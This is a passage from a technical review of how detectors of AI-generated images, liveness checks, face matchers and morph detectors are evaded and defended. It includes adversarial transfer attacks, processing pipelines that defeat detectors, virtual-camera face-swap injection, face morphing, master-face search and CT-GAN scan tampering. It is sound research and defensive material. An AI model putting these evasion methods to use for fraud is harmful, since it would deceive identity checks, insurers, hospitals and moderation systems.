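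| What the attacker can use | Detectors tested | ROC AUC, ordinary images | ROC AUC, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's weights | seven (Eddoubi and colleagues) | about 0.7 to 0.99 | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| One other detector | four (Mavali and colleagues) | 0.88 on average | 0.49 on average |
| Several other detectors | the same seven, each left out in turn | about 0.7 to 0.99 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
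| Several other detectors | five that other groups had trained (Eddoubi and colleagues) | 0.70 to 0.93 | 0.15 to 0.67 |
| Several other detectors | HIVE, a commercial service (Mavali and colleagues) | 0.99 | 0.77 |

ROC AUC can fall close to 0, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the attacks alter both photographs and generated images, so the generated images end up with lower scores than the photographs. In Eddoubi and colleagues' tests, the attacks reduced ROC AUC by 65% to 87%, compared with 10% to 16% for random noise within the same limits.

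An attacker with only one surrogate detector needs one that resembles the target. De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection* that CLIP-based detectors are as vulnerable to white-box attacks as convolutional ones, but that attacks don't transfer easily between the two types. An attacker can get around this by using surrogates of both types. With the strongest such attack, Mavali and colleagues reduced the average ROC AUC of their four detectors to between 0.00 and 0.02 (their paper gives both figures). The average stayed below 0.1 after resizing and compression typical of social media.

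The commercial detector, HIVE, did better, but its ROC AUC understates how much the attack hurt it in practice. At a false positive rate of 5%, HIVE caught 99% of ordinary generated images but only 30% of attacked ones. The company confirmed the result, though the test used only 200 images. On the harder of two image collections, the attack mainly caused HIVE to mistake photographs for generated images. When the limit on pixel changes rose from 4/255 to 8/255, the share of photographs HIVE accepted as real fell from 82% to 69%, while the share of generated images it caught rose from 72% to 82%. Mavali and colleagues suggest that the stronger perturbation itself looked like a sign of generation.

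Some evasion requires no machine-learning skill. In *WildFakeToolBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used advice from public websites to build 156 image-processing programs without consulting any detector, then ran them on 105 generated images. Against each of six detectors, the most effective program made 25% to 100% of the previously caught images pass as photographs. The average program succeeded only 3% to 23% of the time, even with up to five attempts per image.

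With eight selected programs and combinations of them, more than 80% of the images had at least one version that passed. But the test allowed up to 1,275 attempts per image, far more than a service that limits resubmissions would accept. Li, Jiang and colleagues had also chosen the programs because they succeeded on the same images.

### Robust encoders

RobustCLIP is a version of CLIP trained to produce nearly the same features for an image before and after an attack. Mavali and colleagues replaced CLIP with it in UnivFD and trained only the linear classifier on top. The table shows results under their strongest attack. The limits in the first column are those used in training the encoder.

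| Encoder | ROC AUC, ordinary | ROC AUC, attacked | Caught at 5% false positives, ordinary | Caught at 5% false positives, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.914 | 0.001 | 65.9% | 0.0% |
| RobustCLIP, 2/255 | 0.883 | 0.605 | 62.4% | 16.9% |
| RobustCLIP, 4/255 | 0.844 | 0.722 | 54.4% | 29.7% |

The paper's text gives slightly higher values for the attacked images, 0.689 and 0.757. With either set of figures, the gain on attacked images is large compared with the loss of three to seven points on ordinary images. The better version still misses about 70% of attacked images at a false positive rate of 5%. The attack also used other detectors as surrogates, so an attacker with the defended detector's weights could probably evade it more often.

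### Adversarial training of detectors

Adversarial training works well for object classifiers but can fail completely for detectors of AI-generated images. In *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried several versions of adversarial training on two large collections of varied images. Accuracy stayed at around 50% on both ordinary and attacked images, whichever detector they used. The same kind of network did not fail this way when they trained it to tell dogs from cats.

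They describe the failure in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(\tilde Z;Y) \approx I(Z;Y) + I(\Delta Z;Y \mid Z)$$

During adversarial training of a detector, the mutual information between an image's features and its correct label stayed near zero even for unattacked images, so the features revealed almost nothing about whether an image was real or generated. A likely cause of this collapse is that a generator's traces can be smaller than the change an attack is permitted to make. An attack within 8/255 usually leaves a horse recognisable, but it may erase the only evidence that the horse is generated, leaving the detector nothing to learn.

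Adversarial training can work on faces, which are more uniform than most other images. In *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained one ResNet-50 on five sets of faces and another on only two of them, LFW and SFHQ. Without adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 0% on every set. The table gives the other results as percentages.

| Test set | Contents | Five sets: ordinary training | Five sets: adversarial training | Five sets: adversarial training, attacked | Two sets: ordinary training | Two sets: adversarial training | Two sets: adversarial training, attacked |
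|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | photographs | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.02 | 94.35 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
| LFW | photographs | 99.97 | 99.92 | 89.02 | 100.0 | 92.67 | 64.07 |
| Selfie | photographs | 99.99 | 99.72 | 97.18 | 41.36 | 11.05 | 6.37 |
| SFHQ | generated | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.98 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.73 |
| SDFace | generated | 99.98 | 82.53 | 70.77 | 86.89 | 99.39 | 64.50 |

When all five sets are used in training, adversarial training barely lowers accuracy on ordinary images, except on SDFace, where accuracy falls 17 points. The adversarially trained detector labelled over 98% of CelebA's photographs as generated, so it may call most unfamiliar faces generated. Its 64.5% accuracy on attacked SDFace images may therefore not show, as Sun and colleagues claim, that robustness carries over to unfamiliar faces. On a collection based on ImageNet, the detector gave the same answer for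 every image. Adversarial training took 15 hours instead of 3.3.

Training on DIRE's reconstruction errors instead of the images raised accuracy on attacked SDFace images to 99.9%. However, the published procedure computes the attack on the image without going through the reconstruction, much like the shortcuts that inflated early scores for purification. Reconstruction does not protect detectors in general. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) increased the reconstruction errors of generated images so that detectors classified them as photographs. Their attacks also transferred between the three detectors they tested, which all rely on an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

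Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose TRIM, a defence that needs no retraining. White-box attacks tend to make a detector extremely confident in the wrong answer, and black-box attacks to leave it close to undecided. TRIM therefore treats unusually high or low confidence as a sign of attack and reverses the detector's answer. It does the same if slight blurring, cropping or flipping changes the detector's output sharply. They report accuracy 34 and 29 points above the best earlier defence on their two datasets, with almost no loss on ordinary images.

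Reversing the verdict is risky, though, because an attacker could trigger the reversal on an image that the detector had correctly identified as generated. The overconfidence is also a problem for defences that withhold a verdict when the detector is uncertain, because a successful white-box attack may leave the detector confident in the wrong verdict.

### Retraining on attacked images

A developer can also collect attacked images once and add them to the training set, which requires less computation than generating new ones at every training step. In *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection*, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) tested this against an attack that alters the generator and adds no noise to its images, and found it effective as a temporary measure. Encoders pretrained on more data than the attacker's encoder also resisted the attack better.

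Retraining a detector protects it only temporarily because the attacker can retrain too, as Dunn and colleagues did for 30 rounds with handwritten digits. Retraining need not greatly reduce the detector's accuracy on ordinary images. When Cao and colleagues retrained a detector on images that had fooled it, its accuracy on images from other generators improved.

Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, try to make detectors robust without using any attacked images. They shuffle and rotate patches of each image to hide its subject, analyse the noise that a denoising network extracts, and add statistics sensitive to extreme values. With these changes, the D³ detector's accuracy on images from Abdullah and colleagues' attack rose from 81.9% to 97.15%.

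The attack may have caused few of D³'s original errors, because the detector was only 80.8% accurate on ordinary images from the same generator. The improved version, unlike the original, had trained on such images, which could account for much of its gain.

### Ensembles

Because attacks transfer poorly between CLIP-based and convolutional detectors, combining the two should help against an attacker who has a surrogate of only one type. The benefit depends on how the operator combines their scores. For example, if positive scores mean "generated", an attack on the CLIP-based detector might lower its score for a generated image to −9 while the convolutional detector still gives 3. The average is −3, so the image passes even though the convolutional detector classified it correctly.

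A system that uses two detectors and flags an image when either one does would catch a generated image that evades only one of them. But if each detector has a false positive rate of 1%, the pair could have a rate of up to 2%, and someone who wants to discredit a real photograph would need to fool only one detector. Requiring both detectors to agree would keep the false positive rate at or below 1% and make real photographs harder to discredit, but a generated image would then need to evade only one detector. An operator could also send images on which the detectors disagree to a human reviewer.

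An ensemble of detectors need not do worse on ordinary images. HEDGE, built by Wu, Lu and colleagues, did no worse, but they did not test it against deliberate attacks. An attacker with surrogate models for every type of detector in an ensemble can target them all together, as Eddoubi and colleagues did.

### The total-variation bound

Even without an attacker, detection has a limit if generated images become statistically similar enough to photographs. The total variation distance, TV, measures how far apart the two distributions are:

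$$\mathrm{TV} = \max_E \left| P_{\text{gen}}(E) - P_{\text{photo}}(E) \right|$$

The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of generated images and photographs is the largest difference, over all sets E of possible images, between the share of generated images in E and the share of photographs in E. For example, E could be all images with a certain trace. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The images that a detector flags also form such a set, so the share of generated images it catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV.

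Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit for text detectors that applies equally to images:

$$\text{ROC AUC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

If the total variation distance (TV) between generated images and photographs is 0.5, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. Suppose half of all generated images have a trace that no photograph has, half of all photographs have sensor noise that no generated image has, and the remaining halves are indistinguishable. In a random pair of one generated image and one photograph, at least one is identifiable three-quarters of the time, and the best possible detector then ranks the pair correctly. In the other quarter of cases it has to guess and is right half the time, so its AUROC is 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875.

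The same formula underlies the argument that detection will become impossible. If better generators reduce the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated images to 0.1, no detector can exceed an AUROC of 0.595, and at a TV of 0 no detector can beat chance. Sadasivan and colleagues found that TV fell as language models grew. GAN training also pushes the TV between real and generated images towards 0.

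Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, extended the result to image detectors that must also tolerate noise in an image's features. For a detector whose verdict never changes under noise of size σ, the same formula applies with TV replaced by

$$\psi = \mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{W}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1, and W is the smallest average distance that the features of generated images would have to move to match those of photographs. The limit on ROC AUC is 0.95 if W is twice σ and 0.81 if W equals σ. In experiments with manipulated faces, detectors that tolerated more noise did have lower ROC AUCs. But W depends on the encoder, so an encoder that separates generated images more widely from photographs would raise the limit.

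### Replies to the impossibility argument

The bound does not say how large TV is today, but it can be rearranged to find a minimum:

$$\mathrm{TV} \ge 1 - \sqrt{2(1-\text{ROC AUC})}$$

Two of the detectors in *RAID* reached an AUROC of 0.99 on ordinary images, which implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.86 between the photographs and generated images in that test. The NTIRE winner's AUROCs of 0.9974 on undistorted images and 0.9723 on distorted ones imply TVs of at least 0.93 and 0.76. Photographs and generated images therefore still have very different distributions, at least for the generators in these tests. Images that look more realistic don't necessarily have a lower TV, since classifiers can separate images that people can't.

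When an attack pushes a detector's ROC AUC close to 0, the detector still separates real from generated images almost perfectly, but ranks them in the wrong order. If the two kinds of image were statistically identical, the AUC would be 0.5, so these failures are not evidence that the total variation distance between them is small. The operator can't fix the problem by reversing all the scores, because some images will not have been attacked and their scores would then be wrong.

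The other reply is that a detector can judge many images from one source together. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the total variation distance (TV) between two collections approaches 1 exponentially as the number of independent samples in each grows. Suppose only 10% of each kind of image is identifiable, so that TV is 0.1 for a single image. The chance that none of n images is identifiable is 0.9ⁿ, so TV for collections of n images is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. For ten images this is 0.65, which raises the limit on ROC AUC from 0.595 to 0.94. For 50 images, TV is 0.995.

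Combining evidence from several images could help a marketplace assess a seller with 50 product pictures, but not a newspaper with one photograph from a stranger. The images must also all come from the same kind of source, so the evidence is weaker when an account mixes photographs with generated images. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes an extension to samples that are not independent. Fifty near-copies from one prompt, for example, could provide little more evidence than a single image. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) cautions that longer texts do not guarantee that the error will approach zero, and the same applies to larger sets of images.

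## Face recognition and remote identity checks

A bank that opens accounts online usually asks a new customer to photograph an identity document and take a selfie or a short video. It must then decide whether a live person is in front of the camera, whether that person's face matches the portrait on the document, and whether the document is genuine. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) describes these as the three core parts of such a system. All three depend on a fourth step, capturing the images, and a generated image can interfere at any of the four steps.

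| Stage | What a generated image can do | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Image capture | take the place of the camera's picture | a trusted capture app, detection of substitute cameras |
| Test for a live person | imitate a moving face | detectors, random instructions with time limits |
| Face comparison | match another person's portrait, or several people's | a strict threshold, morph detection |
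| Document check | supply the portrait on a false document | inspection of the document, supervised photographs when it is issued |

### Image capture

In a presentation attack, an impostor shows the camera something, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a face on a tablet. In an injection attack, software inserts images into the data stream, so the check never receives the real camera's picture. The *Injection Attack Detection Market Report & Buyer’s Guide* (2026), from the trade publication Biometric Update, lists virtual cameras (programs that a device treats as cameras) and emulated phones among the means of injection.

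An impostor can show the camera a generated face on a screen or inject a video of one into the identity check. When the face is on a screen, the camera also records reflections, the screen's texture and its flat surface. An injected video has none of these, so a system that looks for screens and masks may not detect it.

One control is to check where the video came from. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) presents a method for detecting virtual-camera software during a session. A more realistic face doesn't make this kind of check easier to pass, but the check often has to rely on information from a phone or computer that the impostor controls.

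Presentation attacks and injection attacks also fall under different testing standards. ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test and report defences against presentation attacks. Its two error rates are the share of attacks that a system accepts and the share of genuine users that it rejects. The standard does not cover injection through a virtual camera, so a good result under it is no evidence that a product can resist injected video. The European standards body CEN published a separate specification for injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024.

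### Tests for a live person

A passive liveness check analyses an ordinary selfie or video. An active one also asks the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head. Active checks work well against a photograph, but an impostor using a real-time face swap can follow the instructions. The software replaces the impostor's face with the victim's and keeps the impostor's pose and expression, so when the impostor turns left, the victim's face appears to turn left.

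*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) describes a system that accepts a user if the face matches the document and the liveness check detects a live person. A good face-swap video can pass both checks because it looks like the victim and a live person is driving it, so the checks are much less independent than they seem.

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, recommends random instructions with strict time limits, among other measures. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested this idea in 108 live sessions with six volunteers. The volunteers appeared as themselves in 36 sessions. In the other 72, one of two public face-swap programs gave them another person's face, and a virtual camera injected the result. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then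 performed five to nine random actions such as turning the head, smiling or covering an eye.

The system accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). Both rates are rough because they come from only six people and exclude sessions that timed out. Rejecting one genuine customer in nine would be a serious problem for a bank.

Firc and colleagues then looked at the scores of one passive detector, whose training data had not included either program's output. Its ROC AUC was 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged its scores over all the actions. Some of this improvement probably comes from averaging over more video, because no single kind of action gave a ROC AUC above 0.943. Head movements raised the ROC AUC against one program from 0.847 to 0.927, though the difference could be due to chance. Covering part of the face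 exposed older face swaps, but against the other program it lowered the ROC AUC from 0.910 to 0.840, possibly because that program was running with a feature for handling objects in front of the face.

The face swap also slowed people's responses. The median time to complete an action was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions and 3.6 and 4.0 seconds with the two face-swap programs. Classifying sessions by response time alone gave a ROC AUC of 0.732. A slow response is weak evidence by itself, since a slow phone or connection could presumably cause the same delay.

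Liveness checks can also wrongly reject genuine users. Howard and colleagues tested nine commercial passive systems on selfies from 634 volunteers, taken with three models of smartphone. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. In office lighting with staff guidance, seven of the nine systems rejected fewer than 3% on every phone. That number fell to four when an app took the picture automatically, and to one in dim light. One system rejected nobody in office lighting but 66% of people in dim light on one of the phones. These errors are an example of ordinary distribution shift, and they can weaken security indirectly if a company responds to complaints by making the check more lenient.

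### Face comparison and morphing

A face matcher turns each face into a list of numbers called an embedding. It is trained to give similar embeddings to photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones to photographs of different people. To compare two faces, the system computes the similarity of their embeddings, often as the cosine of the angle between them, and declares a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system declares a match. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but makes the system reject more genuine users.

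Face morphing takes advantage of the gap between a typical genuine score and the threshold. A morph blends portraits of two people into one picture that resembles both. If their embeddings have a cosine similarity of s, a morph that lies exactly halfway between them has a similarity to each of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+s}{2}}$$

For two people with nothing in common, s is 0 and the result is 0.71. A new photograph of either person won't match their old one perfectly, so suppose that genuine pairs typically score 0.80. The morph's score against a new photograph is then about 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.57. With a threshold of 0.40, the results are:

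| Comparison | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New photograph of Anna, ordinary portrait of Anna | 0.80 | match |
| New photograph of Anna, ordinary portrait of Beth | 0.00 | no match |
| New photograph of Anna, morph of Anna and Beth | 0.57 | match |
| New photograph of Beth, morph of Anna and Beth | 0.57 | match |

Raising the threshold to 0.60 would reject the morph, but it would also reject Anna if her ordinary passport portrait were old enough to score only 0.55. Real morphs don't fall exactly halfway, but a better matcher may still not help, because the morph would lie between Anna and Beth even if the matcher separated them completely.

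Results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) fit this explanation. Biometric Update's report on a May 2026 update, *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, describes leading matchers whose errors on ordinary photographs fell markedly over seven years but whose vulnerability to morphs hardly decreased. NIST's Mei Ngan hopes that work on telling twins apart will also help with morphs, but that problem is far from solved. In NIST slides published by ID4Africa, two leading matchers wrongly matched a pair of twins, and Ngan and her sister, at thresholds meant to allow fewer than one false match in two million comparisons.

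Morphing mainly threatens passports and other documents whose applicants supply their own photographs. If an office issues a passport with a morph in it, the passport is genuine but two people can use it. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025) adds that impostors can put morphs on fake documents for remote checks. Phone apps, desktop programs and generative models can make morphs. *StableMorph* (2025), for example, uses a diffusion model, and NIST has recently added two diffusion methods to its tests.

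### Morph detection

Single-image detectors look for traces of blending in the suspect portrait. Differential detectors compare the portrait with a second photograph known to be genuine, such as one taken at a border gate. The table shows the share of morphs caught in NIST's tests.

| Detector | Share of morphs caught | False alarms on ordinary portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Single-image, 2020 | under 12% in nearly all tests | 1% |
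| Single-image, 2025, familiar morphing software | up to 100% | 1% |
| Single-image, 2025, unfamiliar software | can fall well below 40% | 1% |
| Differential, a leading system, 2026 | about 72% | 1% |

The first row comes from *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020), and the next two come from an August 2025 NIST announcement. The announcement also gives a range of 72% to 90% for the best differential detectors across different kinds of morphing software. Single-image detectors have the same weakness as general detectors of generated images because they learn the traces of particular programs. Differential detectors are more consistent because they mostly compare the identity in the two pictures.

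Printing and scanning also make it harder for offices that accept photographs by post to tell morphs from genuine portraits. In the 2020 tests, most single-image detectors labelled most scanned portraits as morphs, including the genuine ones.

If only one passport application in 1,000 contained a morph, even the 2026 detector would flag about seven morphs and 100 ordinary portraits in every 10,000 applications. Ngan suggests first running such detectors in the background and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. Ngan and Grother describe how a passport office could search its database when someone renews a document. A search with an ordinary portrait should return the applicant's earlier photographs with very high scores, while a search with a morph should return them with lower scores or return photographs of two different people.

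Some consider preventing morphs more effective than detecting them. If staff take the photograph, or a secure booth sends it directly to the office, the applicant has little opportunity to submit a morph. Differential detectors, which compare the submitted photograph with a second one, also depend on trustworthy capture because the second photograph must be genuine. In a remote check, that photograph is usually the selfie, which an impostor may have replaced by injecting another image.

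Two measures describe how well morphs fool face matchers. NIST's *FATE MORPH* reports the share of morphs that match both people, at a threshold that would accept one in 10,000 ordinary comparisons between strangers. The standard ISO/IEC 20059 uses morphing attack potential, which measures whether a morph can fool one or more matchers over several attempts. Morphing attack potential is more informative about a passport that two people will use for years in different countries.

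### Master faces

A morph is made for particular people. A "master face" is a generated face intended to match as many enrolled people as possible, including people about whom the attacker knows nothing. Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, searched the latent codes z of StyleGAN, a GAN that generates faces, for

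$$z^* = \arg\max_z \sum_{x \in D} f\big(M(G(z)),\, M(x),\, \theta\big)$$

Here G is the generator, M the matcher, D a set of photographs, one per person, and θ the threshold. The function f is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts how many people the generated face matches. This count has no useful gradient, so the search repeatedly tests a batch of codes, keeps the best and draws new codes near them.

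In tests on three matchers, Shmelkin and colleagues found that nine master faces together matched 40% to 60% of the 5,749 people in LFW, a standard set of face photographs. A single face sometimes matched more than 20%. The thresholds were set for a false match rate of about 0.1%, so an ordinary stranger's face would match about one person in 1,000. The 40% to 60% figure overstates the threat to new people because the faces were tested on the same people used in the search. When the researchers used separate groups for the search and the test, coverage was 17% to 22%.

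In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021), Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues found that master faces generally still worked when printed or shown on a screen, though the attacked systems had no liveness check. They suggest that matchers map some faces into dense regions of the embedding space, so a face in the middle of such a region matches many of its neighbours.

These results did not carry over to stronger matchers. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum et al., 2022) tested the master faces published by both groups on six matchers from 2019 to 2021. At the same false match rate of 0.1%, the faces matched only 0.01% to 0.31% of people, and their scores looked like those of ordinary strangers. This held even on LFW, which both groups had used in their searches.

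The likely reason is that the original searches found weaknesses of particular matchers. Terhörst and colleagues note that many master faces looked very old or very young, which suggests that the older matchers had trouble telling people of those ages apart. Newer training methods separate the representations of different people's faces more widely and leave fewer crowded regions. But the matchers in the re-test were newer and also weren't the ones used in the searches, so either difference could have contributed to the result. The re-test is strong evidence that one published face won't open many systems, but weaker evidence that a search run directly against a newer matcher would fail. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) later reported high success rates in searches with six matchers.

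Terhörst and colleagues also argue from geometry that a master face would match a smaller share of people as the embedding gains dimensions. If a matcher spread people perfectly evenly, the number of people it could distinguish would grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, while the number one master face could match would grow only as about the cube of the dimensions. In their example, the best possible master face covers 12.5% of people in two dimensions and 7.5% in three, and the share would be tiny in the hundreds of dimensions that real matchers use. They had to extrapolate from calculations in three to ten dimensions, and the false matches between sisters show that real matchers don't spread people evenly, but the downward trend is still convincing.

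*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) agrees that the earlier master faces pose no serious threat to modern systems, but proposes an attack that extracts information about a target system from the match scores it returns. Services can make such attacks harder by limiting the number of attempts and returning only a yes or no. In a remote identity check, an attacker who already has the victim's document and can imitate the portrait on it would have little use for a master face.

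### Document checks and the weakest stage

The last stage is to decide whether the document is genuine, usually from a photograph of it. An attacker could use a generative model to make the portrait for a forged card or a picture of the whole card. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets authentication standards, includes deepfakes and face morphs in the test requirements of its *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2024). A morph in a properly issued passport is much harder to catch at this stage, because the passport's security features are all real.

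The US Department of Homeland Security ran separate tests of commercial products for matching, liveness and document checks in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). Biometric Update covered the results in *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* and *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The table shows how many products stayed within the department's limits.

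| Stage | Products | Within the limit for accepting fraud | Within the limit for rejecting genuine users | Within every limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face comparison | 16 | at least 10 | at least 10 | 10 |
| Liveness, active | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Liveness, passive | 12 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Document check | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Face comparison was clearly the strongest stage, but it performed worse when the impostor and victim had similar demographics. The median product made 11 times as many false matches in those cases, and only seven of the 16 products had acceptable rates.

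The document check was probably the weakest stage. One product rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of fraudulent ones. Another rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. Liveness checks were only slightly better overall. A smaller share of them stayed within every limit (two of 18, compared with one of seven document checks), but the best were much better. The leading passive product accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected under 0.5% of genuine users. The other stages also have more difficulty correcting errors in the document check, because an applicant who puts their own portrait on a forged card is a live person whose face matches the card.

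This ranking applies to fraud in general. The document test used fraudulent documents from a government laboratory, and the liveness test covered presentation attacks, so neither measures resistance to injected face swaps. For generated video, the most worrying gap is at capture, and the best direct evidence of it here is a small experiment by Firc and colleagues.

### Recorded fraud

Police evidence confirms that criminals have used generated faces against identity checks, but it doesn't establish how often. Hong Kong police said in February 2024 that fraudsters had used eight stolen identity cards the previous year to make 90 loan applications and register 54 bank accounts, and had used deepfakes to trick face recognition at least 20 times. In a better-known Hong Kong case, an employee transferred US$25 million after a video call with a fake finance chief. That is a different problem, because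 the generated video deceived a person and no face matcher or liveness check was involved.

Figures for morphs are scarcer still. Ngan and Grother say the prevalence of morphs is unknown and cite only a few cases, including some in Slovenia and a 2018 stunt in which activists obtained a German passport with a blended portrait. Ordinary border and immigration procedures uncovered the known cases. Offices without morph detectors would miss many others, so the small number of recorded cases is poor evidence that morphs are rare.

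## Other deployed systems and the use of provenance marks

An identity check can compare a selfie with a document, but many other services have only the image itself, such as a photograph of a dented car sent to an insurer, a scan sent to a hospital program, or an upload to a social media company. A vision system can correctly detect a dent or tumour in a generated image and still contribute to a wrong decision, because the dent or tumour does not exist. Attacks on driving and surveillance systems instead make the system misidentify what is in front of it.

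### Insurance, expense and delivery claims

Insurers use vision models to estimate damage from photographs, expense programs read totals from photographed receipts, and delivery apps keep doorstep photographs as proof of delivery. TechCrunch reported in January 2026 that DoorDash had banned a driver who seemed to have faked a delivery with an AI-generated photograph. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents that AppZen, which sells expense-checking software, found that September, compared with none the year before. These reports confirm that such fraud happens, but a vendor's count of the cases it noticed is weak evidence of how common it is.

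Succinct Labs' *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) tested seven commercial detectors on this kind of fraud. The company used five recent generators to alter genuine photographs by adding damage to a car, putting a food delivery bag on a doorstep, damaging a product or doubling every price on a receipt. The table gives the percentage of altered images that each detector caught.

| Detector | Car damage | Delivery | Damaged product | Receipt |
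|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthScan | 97.1 | 88.4 | 91.5 | 99.8 |
| AI or Not | 96.8 | 98.0 | 86.7 | 73.6 |
| Resemble | 86.3 | 92.9 | 68.9 | 84.6 |
| SightEngine | 30.0 | 23.1 | 37.2 | 16.1 |
| Illuminarty | 25.6 | 20.6 | 37.2 | 20.5 |
| RealityDefender | 19.1 | 23.2 | 30.9 | 3.9 |
| Winston AI | 5.1 | 34.9 | 19.8 | 0.3 |

The top three detectors wrongly flagged at most 5% of the genuine photographs in these four groups, so a good detector can be useful even when only part of a picture is fake. Several of the others did much better on pictures generated entirely from text. Illuminarty, for example, caught 79% of generated food photographs.

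Succinct Labs then applied a fixed series of ordinary changes to the images from the two generators that had been hardest to detect, Gemini 3 Pro Image and Grok Imagine. It chose the changes, which included slight rotation, blur, added grain, cropping and JPEG compression, without consulting any detector. The catch rates of the best three detectors fell from 98% to 36%, from 90% to 11%, and from 90% to 13%. In one example, adding a bag to a photograph of a doorstep raised the average detector score from 0.21 to 0.69, and the processing then lowered it to 0.17. TruthScan remained usable on Gemini's images even after a stronger version of the processing.

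Succinct Labs concludes that detection has fundamental limits and that cryptographically proving pictures are authentic is the better approach. The company develops cryptographic software, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It also altered only generated images, so its test does not show how often the same changes would make a detector flag a genuine photograph.

The most useful check in these cases is often a record that the claimant did not supply. For example, a receipt edited to double the total no longer matches the card payment. A delivery app can accept only photos taken with its own camera function and compare the phone's location with the delivery address, and an insurer can have someone inspect the car before paying a large claim.

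### Medical scans

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed in *CT-GAN* that an intruder in a hospital's network could change whether radiologists and screening software find a tumour in a patient's CT scan. Their program cuts a small cube out of a three-dimensional lung scan, blanks its centre, fills the gap with a GAN and pastes the cube back. One GAN was trained to fill the gap with a tumour, and another with healthy tissue.

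Mirsky and colleagues gave three radiologists a mixture of 70 altered and 30 authentic scans. Before the radiologists knew about the attack, they diagnosed cancer in 99% of the cases with an added tumour and found no cancer in 94% of those with a tumour removed. After learning about it, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the additions and 87% of the removals, though these percentages are rough because the second round used only 20 scans. A leading lung cancer screening model misdiagnosed every altered scan. With permission, the team also placed a device in a working hospital and intercepted scans crossing its network.

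Whole medical images are now easy to generate too. In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (2026), Tordjman and colleagues showed 17 radiologists a mixture of genuine X-rays and ones made with ChatGPT. Before the radiologists knew the purpose of the study, seven noticed that some images were generated. Once they knew, the radiologists classified 75% of the images correctly on average. A wholly generated X-ray could support a false insurance or injury claim, whereas a scan altered by CT-GAN keeps the real patient's anatomy and could lead to the wrong treatment.

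Detectors can help identify altered medical scans. *Back-in-Time Diffusion* (Grabovski, Yasur and colleagues, 2024) used a diffusion model to look for changes in CT and MRI scans, with an average ROC AUC of 0.90 for added tumours and 0.96 for removed ones. But such tampering is presumably very rare, so most alarms would be false. Hospitals have a better option because, unlike most recipients of images, they control the scanner. If the scanner signs each scan and the hospital's software checks the signature, the check will reveal any later change, whatever tool the intruder used.

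### Content moderation

Platforms remove known illegal images by reducing every upload to a short fingerprint, called a perceptual hash, and comparing it with the fingerprints of images that people have already confirmed as illegal. A very simple method divides the picture into four areas and records whether each is brighter than the average, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Areas with brightnesses of [200, 60, 180, 90] average 132.5, so the fingerprint is 1010. Compression might change the brightnesses to [196, 66, 177, 93], which still gives 1010. Meta's PDQ, a widely used public program, makes fingerprints of 256 ones and zeros, and Meta suggests treating two images as the same if at most 31 of them differ.

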